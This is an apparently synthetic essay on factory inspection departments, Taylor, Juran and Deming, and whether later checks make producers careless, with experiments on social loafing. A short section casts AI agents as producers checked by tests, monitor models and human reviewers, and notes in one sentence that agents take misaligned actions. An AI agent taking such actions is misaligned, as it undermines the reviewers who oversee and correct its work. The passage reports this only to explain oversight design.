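# Separate inspection departments and the loss of producer ownership of quality

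## What does it mean for a producer to own quality?

An inspection department is a factory unit, separate from production and with its own chief, that accepts or rejects what production has made. American manufacturers set up many such departments in the early twentieth century, when Frederick W. Taylor's "scientific management" was moving the planning of work from workers and foremen to engineers. In *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States-Part 1*, the quality consultant Juran (1995) describes how the belief then took hold that quality was the inspection department's responsibility. Other writers on quality went further, arguing that the departments led workers to leave quality to the inspector. Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, and later many software companies, gave much of the checking back to the people who did the work.

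AI agents have revived the argument. An agent can write and run software over many steps without a person directing each one, and companies may check its work with tests, automated reviewers and human approval. If inspectors made factory workers careless, heavy review might do the same to the people who build and use agents, and conceivably to the agents. Whether it would depends largely on what factories lost, if anything, when they moved inspection out of production.

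### One shaft in three shops

In the first shop, a craftsman turns a steel shaft on a lathe to fit a bearing, measures it, and takes off a little more metal if it is too thick. He is the producer, meaning whoever makes the thing being checked, whether a machine operator, a software developer or an AI agent. His measuring is self-inspection, in which the producer checks the work before passing it on. If he misses a shaft that is too thin and the customer builds it into a machine, that is an escape, a defect that gets past every check and reaches the user.

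In medieval Europe, guild committees marked flawless goods, according to *The History of Quality*, a page by the American Society for Quality (ASQ). The later check, meaning any inspection, test or review by someone else after the producer has finished, is therefore much older than the inspection department. Craftsmen often added their own mark, which at first served to trace faulty items, so people knew who was responsible for them.

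The second shop is a factory where an operator turns shafts all day and the foreman employs an inspector to measure them. Juran describes this as the practice in large production departments before Taylor, when full-time inspectors reported to the production supervisor. The inspector is close enough to the operator to hand back a bad shaft and explain what is wrong with it. But he works for the foreman, who may worry most about the day's output and can tell him to let a doubtful batch through.

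In the third shop, the inspector works for a chief inspector in a separate department. The operator sends a tray of shafts there and starts on the next tray. The attraction of this arrangement is that the foreman can no longer pass a doubtful batch. But the operator may never hear about a bad shaft, or may hear about it days later, after the lathe has made several hundred more.

A factory needs to measure quality at handover to know how well its operators work, rather than how well its inspectors sort. First-pass yield is the share of work that is right when the producer first hands it over. If 950 of 1,000 shafts are right at that moment, the first-pass yield is 95%, even if the shop later repairs the other 50 and ships them all. Assembly Magazine defines it almost the same way, as parts usable without rework divided by all parts made. The definitions differ when a craftsman trims his own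 shaft before handing it over, which a strict count of the process would treat as rework. Inspection departments supposedly eroded this kind of care, so counting from the handover makes more sense here.

### Four parts of ownership

A producer owns quality when he knows the standard, can check his work against it, has the authority to stop or correct the work, and answers for its defects. The first three conditions are close to what Juran, in *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States-Part 2*, calls worker self-control: the means to know the quality goals, to know the actual performance, and to adjust the process when the two differ. Juran argues that workers who have all of these can decide for themselves whether a process should keep running. Answering for defects is not on his list, but ownership requires it because a worker could meet the other three conditions and still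 lose nothing when bad work leaves the building.

A producer can easily have some parts of ownership without the others. Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, remarks that training for a new job may amount to watching a seasoned worker for a time. Someone who learned that way may know the motions without knowing what makes a shaft acceptable. Other workers know the standard but lack the means to check their work. At the Hawthorne Works, Western Electric's telephone factory, most measuring instruments in the 1920s were of the go/no-go type, which Juran says made it easy to sort good products from bad. Such a gauge shows that a shaft has failed, but not that the last twenty have been drifting towards the limit, which an operator needs to know to act in time. Deming knew a plant that had counted each operator's defective items for the month but not the total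 each had made, so nobody could calculate a defect rate.

The most damaging split is between authority and blame, when workers are blamed for defects they have no authority to fix. Deming distinguishes between special and common causes of defects. A special cause affects a particular worker or machine, and the worker can correct it. A common cause, such as unsuitable raw material or poor light, affects everyone on the job, and only management can remove it. His example is a skilled worker who stencilled the numbers onto the dials of instruments made by 100 others. Each spoiled dial was expensive because the instrument had already been calibrated. The plant manager insisted that she knew her job and that every bad dial could have been a good one. Deming asked for her weekly defect figures, found them statistically stable, and concluded that she could not lower them without a completely new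 start. Until then nobody had considered that she might be unable to improve.

Operators also inherit defects from earlier steps. If a shaft goes through ten operations and each one independently gets it right 95% of the time, only about 60% of shafts finish without a defect (0.95 to the tenth power). Even if the tenth operator works perfectly, that rises only to about 63%. In a passage reproduced by the Deming Institute, Deming estimated from his own experience that the system accounts for 94% of troubles. Quality Magazine states as fact that the manager owns 94% of the responsibility. The same article has a more useful example, in which a worker knows that the process cannot meet the requirement and must alert his supervisor, who has the authority and the duty to correct it. If a defective product gets out, they share the responsibility with the chief executive.

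Producers can own quality even when someone else checks their work later. *Integrated Manufacturing Self‐control* (Lavy, 1994) describes a system in which workers inspect their own output, because they find defects better and faster than an auditor would, while an auditor samples production lots to work out how well each worker is doing. These workers do their own checking but are still accountable to someone else. In the third shop, the operator may have a drawing and a good micrometer, but another department decides whether to pass the shaft and takes the blame for a bad one.

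### AI agents as producers

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, such as writing and running code. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this process as a loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it instructions and tools, keeps the loop going, and determines when its work is acceptable. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, counts a product as an agent only if it reliably makes at least three tool calls on its own and works from a general description of the task rather than step-by-step instructions. An agent's builder is the person or company that trains it, sets it up, or hands in its work as their own. These can be three parties, such as a laboratory that trains the model, a software firm that writes the harness,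 and a developer who submits the resulting code under her own name.

The agent's work may go through several checks. The agent can inspect its own work by running tests. A second model can read the code or the reasoning the agent wrote while producing it. A human reviewer can approve the result, or approve individual steps if the agent pauses for permission. Finally, monitoring in use can catch defects that the earlier checks missed. Agents still make errors and take misaligned actions, which *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives as the reason for research into designs that keep a human in the loop. A builder can hand over parts of ownership by giving the agent the standard, the means to check its work and permission to correct it. Accountability for defects is harder to hand over because nobody can sue or dismiss an agent in any ordinary sense, so it stays with a builder or with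 no one.

### The producer's care and the checker's care

Much of the confusion about inspection comes from treating carelessness by inspectors and carelessness by producers as the same problem. *Deming's Point 3 of 14* (Baudin, 2012), a manufacturing consultant's commentary, reports Deming's view that inspection is a poor filter partly because responsibility becomes diluted when a product goes through several inspections. This view concerns inspectors. Two inspectors may each relax because the other is there, while the operator at the lathe works exactly as before. The operator can also become careless while the inspectors remain careful.

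The two kinds of care need different measures. First-pass yield belongs to the producer. For the checker, ISTQB's *Glossary 3.2 GA Release Notes*, from the board that certifies software testers, has the defect detection percentage: the defects that one level of testing finds, divided by those plus the ones that anybody finds afterwards. With one check, and at most one defect per shaft, the two figures combine simply:

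escapes = shafts made × (1 − first-pass yield) × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a shop makes 1,000 shafts a month with a first-pass yield of 95%, and inspectors catch 80% of the bad ones. Of the 50 bad shafts, they send back 40, and 10 reach customers. A year later the yield has dropped to 90%, but inspectors now catch 90% of the bad shafts. They send back 90 of the 100, and 10 still reach customers. Researchers who counted only complaints would not see that the operators are making twice as many bad shafts.

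Both figures can be too high. The inspectors' records would put the first month's yield at 96%, because they count the 10 missed shafts as good. The detection rate includes only defects that somebody eventually finds, and some never turn up. First-pass yield also depends on more than the producer's care. Deming charted 20 workers on the same operation and found a stable process with 2% defective, a level that he thought only management could improve.

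A developer who uses AI agents can be both checker and producer. She checks the agent's code when she reads it, and she answers for it as a producer would when she submits it as her own. An experiment in which people approve bad AI output too readily is evidence about checking. Showing that review makes builders careless would require comparing the work they hand over when they expect a thorough review with what they hand over when they do not.

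### Three claims that travel together

In three consecutive sentences of his history's closing summary, Juran describes Taylor's system, inspection departments outside production's control, and the belief that those departments were now responsible for quality. Soon after, he credits Japan's lead in quality to improvement and prevention rather than inspection. The summary makes or suggests three claims that each need their own evidence, although it reads as a single story.

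The claim that Taylor's system caused the split between production and inspection is historical. Company records could test it if they show when inspectors changed bosses and what else was changing at the time. In *The History of Quality in Industry*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, Kolb and Hoover (2012) repeat the link to Taylor but add another cause, that products had become more complicated and jobs more specialised. Their references include histories by Juran and ASQ, so the agreement between these accounts is weaker support for the claim than it looks.

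Another claim is that separating inspection from production made workers less careful. Workers' beliefs about who is responsible for quality don't settle this, since a machinist may think the inspector answers for bad shafts and still take pride in good ones. The claim survives in software. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) warns that with independent testing "developers may lose a sense of responsibility for quality", but offers no evidence. Relevant evidence would be first-pass yield before and after a change in inspection, or experiments that vary whether people expect a later check. Deming's charts cannot rule the effect out. If a separate department made every operator slightly less careful, they would all show the same slightly higher defect rate, which his method would treat as a fault of the system, and in a way it would be one. The effect might also be real but small. Juran thought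 that most quality problems began in managerial and technological processes, and he scorned campaigns that simply told workers to make no mistakes.

The last, practical claim is that returning the checking to producers improves quality. This could hold even if inspection never made anyone careless, because an operator who measures his own shafts learns of a fault at once and can reset the lathe. It could also fail where inspection does make producers careless. Independent testers, as ISTQB points out, tend to recognise different kinds of defects from those that developers find, so a company that gives up its testers may miss more defects than its developers' extra care prevents. A clean test would require a factory that handed back the checking and changed nothing else. Japan's manufacturers don't provide that test because they made other changes in the same years. By Juran's account, their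 senior managers took personal charge of quality, and the companies trained engineers and workers in statistics.

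## Why did factories separate inspection from production, and who then answered for quality?

In most large machine shops around 1900, a workman took all his orders from a single gang boss. In *Shop Management*, first published in 1903, Taylor (1911) described the job as almost impossible to fill. A gang boss in charge of lathes had to read drawings, plan the next job, fix piece rates (the price for each finished piece) and discipline the men. He also had to keep them working fast and see that their work was good. Taylor doubted that one man would do both well, because the "hustler" needed to keep up the pace rarely had the painstaking care and conservative judgment of a good inspector.

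Taylor's remedy was to divide the foreman's job among eight bosses, a system he called functional foremanship. Four of them worked from a planning room and dealt with the workman mostly in writing. A route clerk set the order of jobs, an instruction card clerk wrote out how to do each one, including the depth of cut and the time allowed, and a time and cost clerk kept the records for pay. A disciplinarian dealt with lateness and disobedience. The other four worked on the shop floor. The gang boss now only prepared the work and set it in the machine, while a speed boss supervised the cutting and a repair boss supervised the machine's upkeep. The eighth boss was the inspector. "The inspector is responsible for the quality of the work", Taylor wrote, and both workmen and speed bosses had to finish it to suit him.

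Taken alone, that sentence relieves the workman of answering for defects, but elsewhere in the book Taylor has the company record each man's spoiled work and fine him for it, with the fines going to an accident insurance fund for the workmen. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (Taylor, 1919, a reprint of the 1911 book), the inspector is also one of the workman's teachers. He makes sure that the man understands the drawings, and shows him where the work should be fine and exact and where it can be rough and quick. A workman taught this way would know the standard better than one who had picked up the job by watching a neighbour.

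The workman did lose his say over method. "All possible brain work should be removed from the shop", Taylor wrote, and he knew that critics thought this would weaken independence and self-reliance. Some managers of the old school preferred to let each man choose his own tools and methods and hold him responsible for the results. Taylor saw some merit in that, but he claimed that in 99 cases out of 100 managers let the man choose his methods and then didn't hold him to account unless his work was bad enough to be almost a scandal. Taylor was promoting a rival system, and his figure is plainly rhetorical. But if he was even roughly right, many workers had little accountability for quality even under the old system.

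### The case for independent inspectors

Taylor wanted the inspector to be the first of the new bosses to meet the men. He advised getting the whole inspection system running smoothly before pressing for more output, because otherwise quality would probably fall as quantity rose. Workers on piece rates could earn more by rushing.

An operator might rush and turn 100 shafts a day, 10 of them bad, or measure as he goes and turn 92, 2 of them bad. Either way he makes 90 good shafts. If the shop pays for every shaft, rushing earns him the price of eight more. If an inspector catches every bad shaft and the shop pays only for good ones, rushing earns him nothing extra, and any charge for spoiled steel makes careful work the better choice. But if the inspector catches only half the bad shafts, he passes 95 of the rushed ones and 91 of the careful ones, so the operator is paid for four more shafts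 when he rushes.

Under piecework, an inspector protects quality only if he catches nearly all the bad work, which is unlikely if he answers to a foreman who wants output. In a large shop, Taylor put the inspectors under a chief inspector and the speed bosses under a separate head. When an inspector and a speed boss disagreed, each called in his chief, and if the chiefs also disagreed, the assistant superintendent decided.

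The pressure on production lasted for decades. At the Hawthorne Works in the 1920s, according to Juran, production departments had orders to meet schedules, achieve high productivity and maintain piecework earnings. During the Second World War, the American armed forces gave contractors a coveted prize, the Army-Navy "E", for delivering on time. Shortages of civilian goods after the war kept volume the top priority, and Juran thought it remained so for many years after the shortages ended. Companies raised the rank of their quality departments partly to resist this pressure, but the new quality manager typically reported to the vice president for manufacture, who presumably also had schedules to meet.

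Taylor's most detailed figures on quality come from the Symonds Rolling Machine Company in Fitchburg, Massachusetts, which made steel balls for bicycles. About 120 women inspected the balls by hand. Each rolled a row of them over on the back of her left hand under a strong light and used a magnet to pick out any that were dented, scratched, soft or cracked. Before asking for more speed, the managers set up what Taylor called over-inspection. Four trusted women re-examined lots from the day before, and the foreman changed the lot numbers so they did not know whose work they were checking. The chief inspector then checked one of their lots. Every two or three days the foreman also slipped in a lot with a known number of defective balls.

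The company brought in piecework only after that, with a higher rate for accuracy rather than for quantity. In the end, 35 women did the work of 120. Taylor reports that the balls the company sold under the old system had included 58% more defective ones.

At Symonds, a second check followed the inspectors' work, and their accuracy rose. It is hard to credit the check alone, because weekly pay also nearly doubled, the working day shrank from ten and a half hours to eight and a half, and the foreman dismissed inspectors who stayed slow or careless. The figures are also Taylor's own. Even so, the case counts against the view that a second check always makes people careless. The check produced a result for each inspector by name, and that result affected her wages.

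### "Why did you let this get out?"

Inspection comes much later in Juran's account than in Taylor's. Juran says companies adopted Taylor's separation of planning from execution, productivity rose, and the new emphasis on productivity damaged quality. To restore the balance, factory managers created central inspection departments, each under a chief inspector, and transferred inspectors from production supervisors to them. The supervisors bitterly opposed this. The new departments sampled raw materials and part-finished goods, and usually examined finished goods one by one.

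Juran thought that how managers responded to a failure mattered more than the organisation chart. When a defective product reached a customer, upper managers commonly asked the chief inspector, "Why did you let this get out?" They less often asked the production manager why he had made it that way. Over time, people came to believe that quality was the inspection department's job.

Both questions would have been fair, since a defect escapes only when one person makes it and another misses it. But a chief inspector can do little except catch more defects. In the shop where 10 bad shafts in every 1,000 escaped, the company could cut that to 5 by making half as many bad shafts or by catching 90% of them instead of 80%. If managers question only the chief inspector, they will probably get the second, which requires more inspectors. Juran gives Hawthorne as the extreme case. At its peak around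 1928, its quality department had 5,200 of the plant's more than 40,000 employees, or roughly one in eight.

He had worked at Hawthorne in the 1920s, which makes him a valuable witness, but he was writing almost seventy years later, after a long career of teaching companies to manage quality differently. He gives no figures for the drop in quality that supposedly led managers to create the departments, and his description of Hawthorne suggests other causes for bad parts. Each production department housed a single kind of machine, so unfinished work piled up and clogged the plant's transport. The people who planned the manufacturing did not know how much their processes varied, so even an operator who cared about quality could have produced a lot of scrap.

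Juran concedes that many American goods earned a good reputation under this system and that American companies led the world in some product lines. But a plant like Hawthorne had 5,200 people sorting its output, so the reputation of its goods is weak evidence of how well its operators worked.

### How much of this was Taylor's doing?

Independent inspection long predates Taylor. In the 1720s a French inventor named Deschamps tried to make gun locks with interchangeable parts, under the supervision of an artillery officer, Vallière. Vallière's own inspectors had passed 660 of the locks by 1727, according to the Open University's *Introducing engineering*. Over a century later an American army inspector, Major William Anderson Thornton, owned a set of gauges, displayed on Google Arts & Culture, for checking each part of the Model 1841 rifle. These inspectors worked for the customer, since an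 army that cannot trust its suppliers needs its own people to check the guns, however the suppliers organise their shops.

The American government's Springfield Armory in Massachusetts is a better test because it had much of what people later blamed on Taylor. Tyson (1990), in *Accounting for labor in the early 19th century*, describes a factory that had divided its work among more than 86 occupations by 1820 and paid 192 of its 244 workmen by the piece in 1819. Yet the monthly payroll listed each man by name with the type and quality of his work, and the accounts were designed to make individuals answer for waste. Major Dalliba, who inspected the armory in 1819, wrote that "complete accountability is established and enforced throughout", though he may have been generous because his own army department ran it.

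Springfield was unusual. Tyson cautions against assuming that private factories worked the same way, since the armories had to account to the government. Malone, Raber and colleagues (1989), in *Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms*, also think that historians have exaggerated how widely the armory's methods could apply. Still, Springfield shows that a factory could divide work finely and pay by the piece while holding each workman responsible for his work. If inspection departments did relieve workmen of that responsibility in the 1920s, the division of labour alone was probably not enough to cause it.

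Companies also set up inspection for reasons that had little to do with Taylor. The Bell System, the group of telephone companies that included Western Electric, introduced it in its plants as the network grew and acquired its own factories. Miranti, in *From Product Inspection to Statistical Quality Control*, traces this from 1877 and explains it by the company's strategy and structure. The network could not work economically with unreliable equipment, and the parent company, the manufacturer and the regional operating companies had to divide the job of checking it. By March 1906 the system had an "Engineering Inspection Department"; Miranti's *Corporate Learning and Quality Control at the Bell System, 1877–1929* (2005) cites its memorandum. That was some years before Hawthorne reached the size that struck Juran.

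Taylor deserves part of the credit or blame for separate inspection. While he was foreman of a small machine shop at the Midvale Steel Company in 1882 and 1883, he appointed an inspector with orders to go straight to the men instead of through the gang boss. He says this was when he first saw functional foremanship as a principle in its own right. The owners were so attached to the old chain of command that he did not dare defend the idea to them until years later. Separate inspectors were part of his system almost from the start, which is hard to reconcile with Juran's account that managers added them afterwards to repair the damage to quality. Some managers may have copied Taylor's methods for raising output, ignored his advice to install inspection first, and then seen quality fall. Others may have adopted both together, in which case quality need not have fallen.

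The only outright dissent from Juran comes from a management blog, *Quality Engineering and Management (Product and Process)* (2024), which annotates extracts from his handbook. It rejects his claim that Taylor's system harmed quality by separating planning from execution, arguing that foremen already directed workers and Taylor merely divided one foreman's duties among several. The blog is right that Taylor divided the foreman's job, but he also wrote that workmen in the old shops had done everything he was moving to the planning room, apart from time study and one or two minor functions, so workers did lose some of the planning.

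Not everyone in Taylor's time accepted that quality meant sorting. According to the same extracts from Juran's handbook, the term "control of quality" goes back to G. S. Radford, who used it in 1917 and 1922 for an approach that aimed to prevent defects as well as inspect finished work. His book *The Control of Quality in Manufacturing* came out in 1922, so managers who left quality to the chief inspector in the late 1920s had a published alternative.

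On this evidence, Taylor gave companies a reason to separate inspectors from production and a chart showing how to do it. Even without him, customers who distrusted their suppliers and managers who paid by the piece would probably have pushed factories in that direction. Taylor's inspector was also less remote than those in the departments Juran describes. He stood on the shop floor, spoke directly to the workman, and was supposed to teach him.

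### How responsibility can pass to the inspector

Juran's upper managers passed responsibility to the inspector by choosing whom to question. Pay can have the same effect less visibly. If the shop counts an operator's pieces and never deducts the bad ones, a defect costs him nothing, whatever his managers say about quality. A separate inspection department does not require that kind of pay. Its records could even make deductions easier, because a foreman who wants output may be reluctant to count a man's scrap against him. The payroll at Springfield linked quality to individual workers, while managers at Hawthorne told production to protect piecework earnings and left quality to someone else.

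A separate department can also cut operators off from information they need. Taylor's inspector could carry a bad shaft over to the lathe. By the middle of the century, Juran writes, American departments were finishing their part of the work and "throwing it over the wall" to the next, and the quality department sorted good from bad at the end. Hawthorne's layout must have slowed news of a bad part, since the part might wait a long time between the machine that spoiled it and the machine where the fault showed.

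When operators hear about their defects late or not at all, first-pass yield falls even if nobody has become careless. An operator who never hears about his mistakes and one who hears but doesn't care will both make more bad parts, and the inspector cannot tell them apart. The first needs to know his results, while the second needs a reason to care about them. Writers who say that inspection departments destroyed responsibility often seem to have both kinds of operator in mind.

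Taylor thought that a company would get the full benefit of his system only when cheaper men of "smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines. At the Bethlehem Steel Company, about 95% of the men on the roughing machines, which take off the bulk of the metal, were "handy men" whom the company had trained up from labourers. On the finishing machines, where accuracy matters more, the figure was only about 25%. ASQ's history also describes craftsmen becoming inspectors. If that was common, some of the people best able to recognise a good shaft moved from making shafts to measuring other people's. A new man on the lathe would then leave quality to the inspector because he could not judge it himself, and that skill would be hard to restore.

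Inspectors can also pass responsibility to one another, which is the dilution Deming complained of. Suppose one inspector alone catches 80 of every 100 bad shafts. A second inspector who is equally careful, and who tends to miss different ones, would catch 16 of the remaining 20, leaving 4. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only half of the bad shafts he sees, 25 escape, compared with 20 for one careful inspector. The second inspector no longer helps once both catch less than about 55%. Managers at Symonds addressed this by having the foreman disguise the lots and plant defective balls, so that no inspector could tell when she was being tested and the results showed who had missed what.

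A quality department does not automatically have these effects. *Quality Control* (1961), an article about an American hosiery mill, describes a department that left much of the inspection to the people who handled the stockings. Every operator inspected each stocking on the spot, and substandard work went back to the head of the department that had caused it. Finishing-room employees, who knew which defects were currently turning up in their room, checked a dozen or two of the knitters' socks at the machine. Seamers paid special attention to the part of the stocking that affected the seam. The article describes how the mill was meant to run and gives no defect rates, so we cannot tell from it whether the operators actually made these checks. But each of them had a practical reason to, since a flaw that a seamer missed could spoil her own seam.

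### Deming's case against depending on inspection

The third of Deming's fourteen points for managers was "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". He wanted companies to remove the need for mass inspection by building quality into the product. An inspector who rejects a bad shaft keeps it from reaching the customer, but the company has still paid for the steel and the operator's time, and the lathe is still making bad shafts.

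Deming objected to dependence on inspection, but Baudin notes that he accepted that nobody knew how to make some products, such as integrated circuits, without sorting the output. Lead shot makers also sort their output. They pour molten lead through a sieve, roll the hardened drops down chutes to find the round ones, and remelt the rest. Even the best car makers test every engine before it goes into a car. Baudin says that car and parts companies took up Deming's point in the 1980s, and that aerospace followed. These companies kept inspection but changed its main purpose from filtering out bad units to controlling the process and learning from it.

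Deming also had a rule for deciding when to inspect. Let *k*₁ be the cost of inspecting one part, *k*₂ the cost of letting a bad part into the assembly, and *p* the share of parts that are bad. If the process is stable, the company should inspect every part when *p* is greater than *k*₁/*k*₂, and none when it is smaller. If inspecting a shaft costs 50 cents and taking apart a machine with a bad shaft costs $20, the threshold is 2.5%. A shop with 5% bad shafts should inspect them all, and stop if the share falls to 2%.

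The rule takes *p* as given, but the argument about ownership is that inspection may change it. Suppose operators make 2% bad shafts when nobody checks their work and 3% when somebody does. A manager who measures the rate with inspectors in place sees 3%, calculates that stopping inspection would cost 60 cents a shaft in damage, and keeps paying 50 cents to inspect. Without inspectors, the damage would have been only 40 cents. Ordinary inspection records, even accurate ones, would not reveal that inspection was causing some of the defects, so they can't show whether any real factory was in this position.

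Deming also argues that most defects come from the system, which weighs against the idea that careless workers are the problem. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, he adds that merely pointing out a defective item to a worker whose results are stable is "demoralizing and costly."

Juran reached a similar conclusion in studies during the 1930s and 1940s. He sorted defects by who could have prevented them and found that managers controlled about 80% and workers about 20%. The extracts in *Quality Engineering and Management (Product and Process)* also report similar results from other studies in the 1950s and 1960s.

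If those proportions are right, operators who took less care could do only limited damage. In a shop with 50 bad shafts per 1,000, the operators could have prevented 10, so perfect care would have raised the first-pass yield only from 95% to 96%. If a separate inspection department made them careless enough to turn those 10 into 20, the shop would have 60 bad shafts per 1,000 and a yield of 94%. That loss is worth fixing, but it is much smaller than the collapse that some accounts of inspection departments imply.

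The 80% is hard to use in this way, though, because whether a worker can control a defect depends on what his managers have given him. If they take away an operator's micrometer, stop telling him his results, and forbid him to reset the lathe, most of his defects become management's by Juran's definition. Juran made his studies when many companies already had inspection departments, so his 20% describes workers after the split. Craftsmen who had set their own tools and measured their own work may have controlled considerably more. The split could therefore have done serious harm by taking information and authority away from workers, even if everyone cared about quality almost as much as before, and the resulting defects would be counted as management's.

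That seems to me more plausible than a widespread collapse in conscientiousness, but the factory evidence is too thin to decide it.

Most of the evidence is testimony from practitioners. Taylor, Juran and Deming all advised companies for a living, and each had a method to recommend. Juran reports what upper managers asked and what people came to believe, but gives no defect rates from before and after the inspectors moved. Taylor does compare results before and after his changes at Symonds, but the women there were inspectors, and he changed their pay and hours along with the checks on their work. Tyson and Miranti worked from archives, but they studied accounts and corporate organisation rather than the care workers took.

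## When does a later check make people less careful?

Experiments can avoid the main weakness of the factory evidence because researchers can keep the task and pay the same and change only what people believe about the check. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Some students worked alone. Others double-checked boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the defects it had found.

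The robot's marks were correct for the first 240 boards. In the last 80 it left five defects unmarked. Students who worked with the robot found 3.3 of these on average, while those working alone found 4.2. The two groups did not seem to differ in effort. Each picture stayed blurred except for a small square under the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of a board each student uncovered and for how long. They found no significant difference in either. Both groups also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The researchers suspect that the students with the robot looked at the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

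This result concerns a later checker rather than a producer, since the robot went first and the researchers had scripted its marks. Even the effect on the checker is uncertain, because it is based on five defects and the reported Z score of −1.83 would miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. Any effect may also be due to how seldom the robot's partners had to find a defect themselves, rather than to slacking. By the last 80 boards, the students working alone had faced 72 defects with no marks to help them, whereas the robot had marked every defect its partners came across. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes a "low-prevalence effect", in which searchers who seldom find a target tend to miss it when it does appear. Airports put fake threats into their X-ray images to counter this, much as the foreman at Symonds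 slipped in defective balls.

The robot's help also outweighed the lapse. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If its partner finds 3.3 of the other five and leaves the correct marks alone, the pair misses fewer than two. Students working alone found about 80% of defects, so they would miss about 19 of the 96.

### The person who goes first

To learn whether a later check makes producers careless, researchers have to watch the person who works before it. In Cymek's experiment, participants searched artificial images resembling mammograms for the letter E, which they had to tell apart from stray Fs. Only one image in ten held an E. Some participants worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two.

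In the first experiment, neither inspector would see the other's marks and only the team's combined result would count, so a first inspector could miss an E without anyone on the team knowing who had missed it. Cymek expected both inspectors to put in less effort than people working alone, but the 60 participants showed no sign of this. First inspectors found 4.5 of the nine Es in each batch of 80 images, and people working alone found 3.6. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction to Cymek's prediction.

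In the second experiment, with 57 people, the first inspectors knew that their partner would see their marks. They spent 8.9 seconds on each image, 17% more than the 7.6 seconds spent by people working alone, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.072). The second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a partner but actually came from a reliable script. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, which was significantly less than the first inspectors but not significantly less than people working alone. About two-thirds of the gap between first and second inspectors came from the extra time first inspectors took compared with people working alone.

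Cymek also summarises two earlier experiments, run with Manzey, in which people did quality control for a simulated chemical plant alongside two other tasks. When second inspectors could see the verdicts of a reliable first inspector, they checked much less and missed more. First inspectors did not slacken, whether or not their verdicts went to the second inspector.

Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, tested the person who works before the later check, using participants closer to the trade. The 29 participants, 23 trainees in materials testing and six researchers, examined ultrasonic images of copper parts for canisters that will hold spent nuclear fuel. They had to find 37 possible flaws and measure them. Each participant did the task twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would repeat the work after them. Bertović expected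 them to make less effort when they had a partner. On average, they missed about one flaw either way, and wrongly sized five when alone and six with a partner, which was not a significant difference.

None of these five comparisons found the first person taking less care. But each is small, and groups of about 20 can reliably reveal only large differences. Participants who know they are being studied may work hard regardless, and an hour or two in a laboratory is a poor guide to how carefully a machinist works after ten years of sending trays to the inspection department. The first inspectors were also looking for flaws rather than making things, although missing a flaw is an error in their work much as making a shaft too thin is an error in a machinist's.

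In an experiment by Conte and Jacobs (1997), *Redundant systems influences on performance*, people checked a transcript for 12 planted errors, either alone or with a backup. The backup was another student, a faculty member or a computer, and worked either before or after them. According to Bertović, people with a backup made more errors than people working alone. That comparison combines people who worked before the backup with people who worked after it, so it does not show which group became less careful. In Cymek's description of the experiment, people did worse when they followed a highly reliable colleague, but not when the colleague was less reliable.

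Auditing seems a natural setting for studying producers, because preparers write up their evidence and conclusions in workpapers knowing that a reviewer will read them. *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation* (2007) compares face-to-face review with remote electronic review, using pairs of preparers and reviewers. Both groups of preparers expect a review, so the comparison can show whether the form of review changes the documentation, but not whether review makes preparers careless. Testing that would require a group of preparers who expect no review.

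Interviews with hospital staff give a more pessimistic picture than the experiments do. Cymek cites studies in which staff warned that when two people check a medication dose, each may feel less responsible, skip the check when time is short, or defer to the more senior person. Like Juran's evidence, this is testimony, and it doesn't distinguish between the nurse who works out the dose and the nurse who confirms it.

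### Knowing whose mistake it was

Psychologists had reason to expect first inspectors to put in less effort. In rope-pulling tests that Ringelmann reported in 1913, pairs pulled 7% less than the sum of what their members could pull alone, groups of three 15% less, and groups of eight 51% less. Some of that loss could come from people pulling at different moments. In 1974 Ingham and three colleagues removed this problem by having people pull alone while believing that others were pulling with them. As Bertović recounts, people still pulled less hard when they thought they were in a group of two or three. This tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone is called social loafing.

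In 1993 Karau and Williams combined the many later experiments in a meta-analysis. They found that people loaf more when nobody can tell who did what, when a partner is already doing well, and when their own work duplicates someone else's. Their explanation was that people work less hard if they doubt that their effort will improve their own performance, that their performance will affect the group's result, or that the group's result will bring them something they value.

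An inspection department could weaken an operator's reasons to be careful in two ways. If inspectors catch nearly every bad shaft, his care has little effect on what the customer receives. And if shafts from 20 lathes go into the same bin, nobody can tell which ones he made, so careful work doesn't improve anyone's opinion of him. The factory can fix the second problem and still keep its inspectors by marking each tray with the operator's name.

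*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) shows how much the prospect of individual feedback can matter. Participants watched for failures in an automated process, alone or with a partner, while also doing other tasks. When told that only the team would be evaluated, people with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two together did no better than one person. When people with a partner expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and the two together did better than one. The partners worked at the same time, so the study did not test a later check, but the job was the same in both conditions and only the expected feedback differed.

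This is hard to reconcile with Cymek's first inspectors, who did not loaf even though they could expect no individual feedback. One possible reason is that they had no other tasks. People with several tasks can save effort on one to spend it on another. A machinist on piece rates has that choice, because every minute he spends measuring a shaft delays the next one. But the first inspectors in the simulated chemical plant also had other tasks, and they did not slacken. Perhaps going first matters in itself, because no one has checked the work yet, whereas partners who watch the same dials can each assume that the other is watching.

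People also adjust how careful they are to how good they think the other person is. In an experiment by Marold that Bertović describes, participants monitored an automated system more carefully after hearing that their partner might be loafing. Bertović saw something similar in her own second experiment. She told some of the later checkers that the inspector before them was highly experienced, but that inspector had found only 66% of the flaws. The checkers could see the mistakes, and they did not become less careful. A producer who knows that the inspectors miss a lot may likewise have more reason to be careful than one who trusts them completely.

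### Answering to someone

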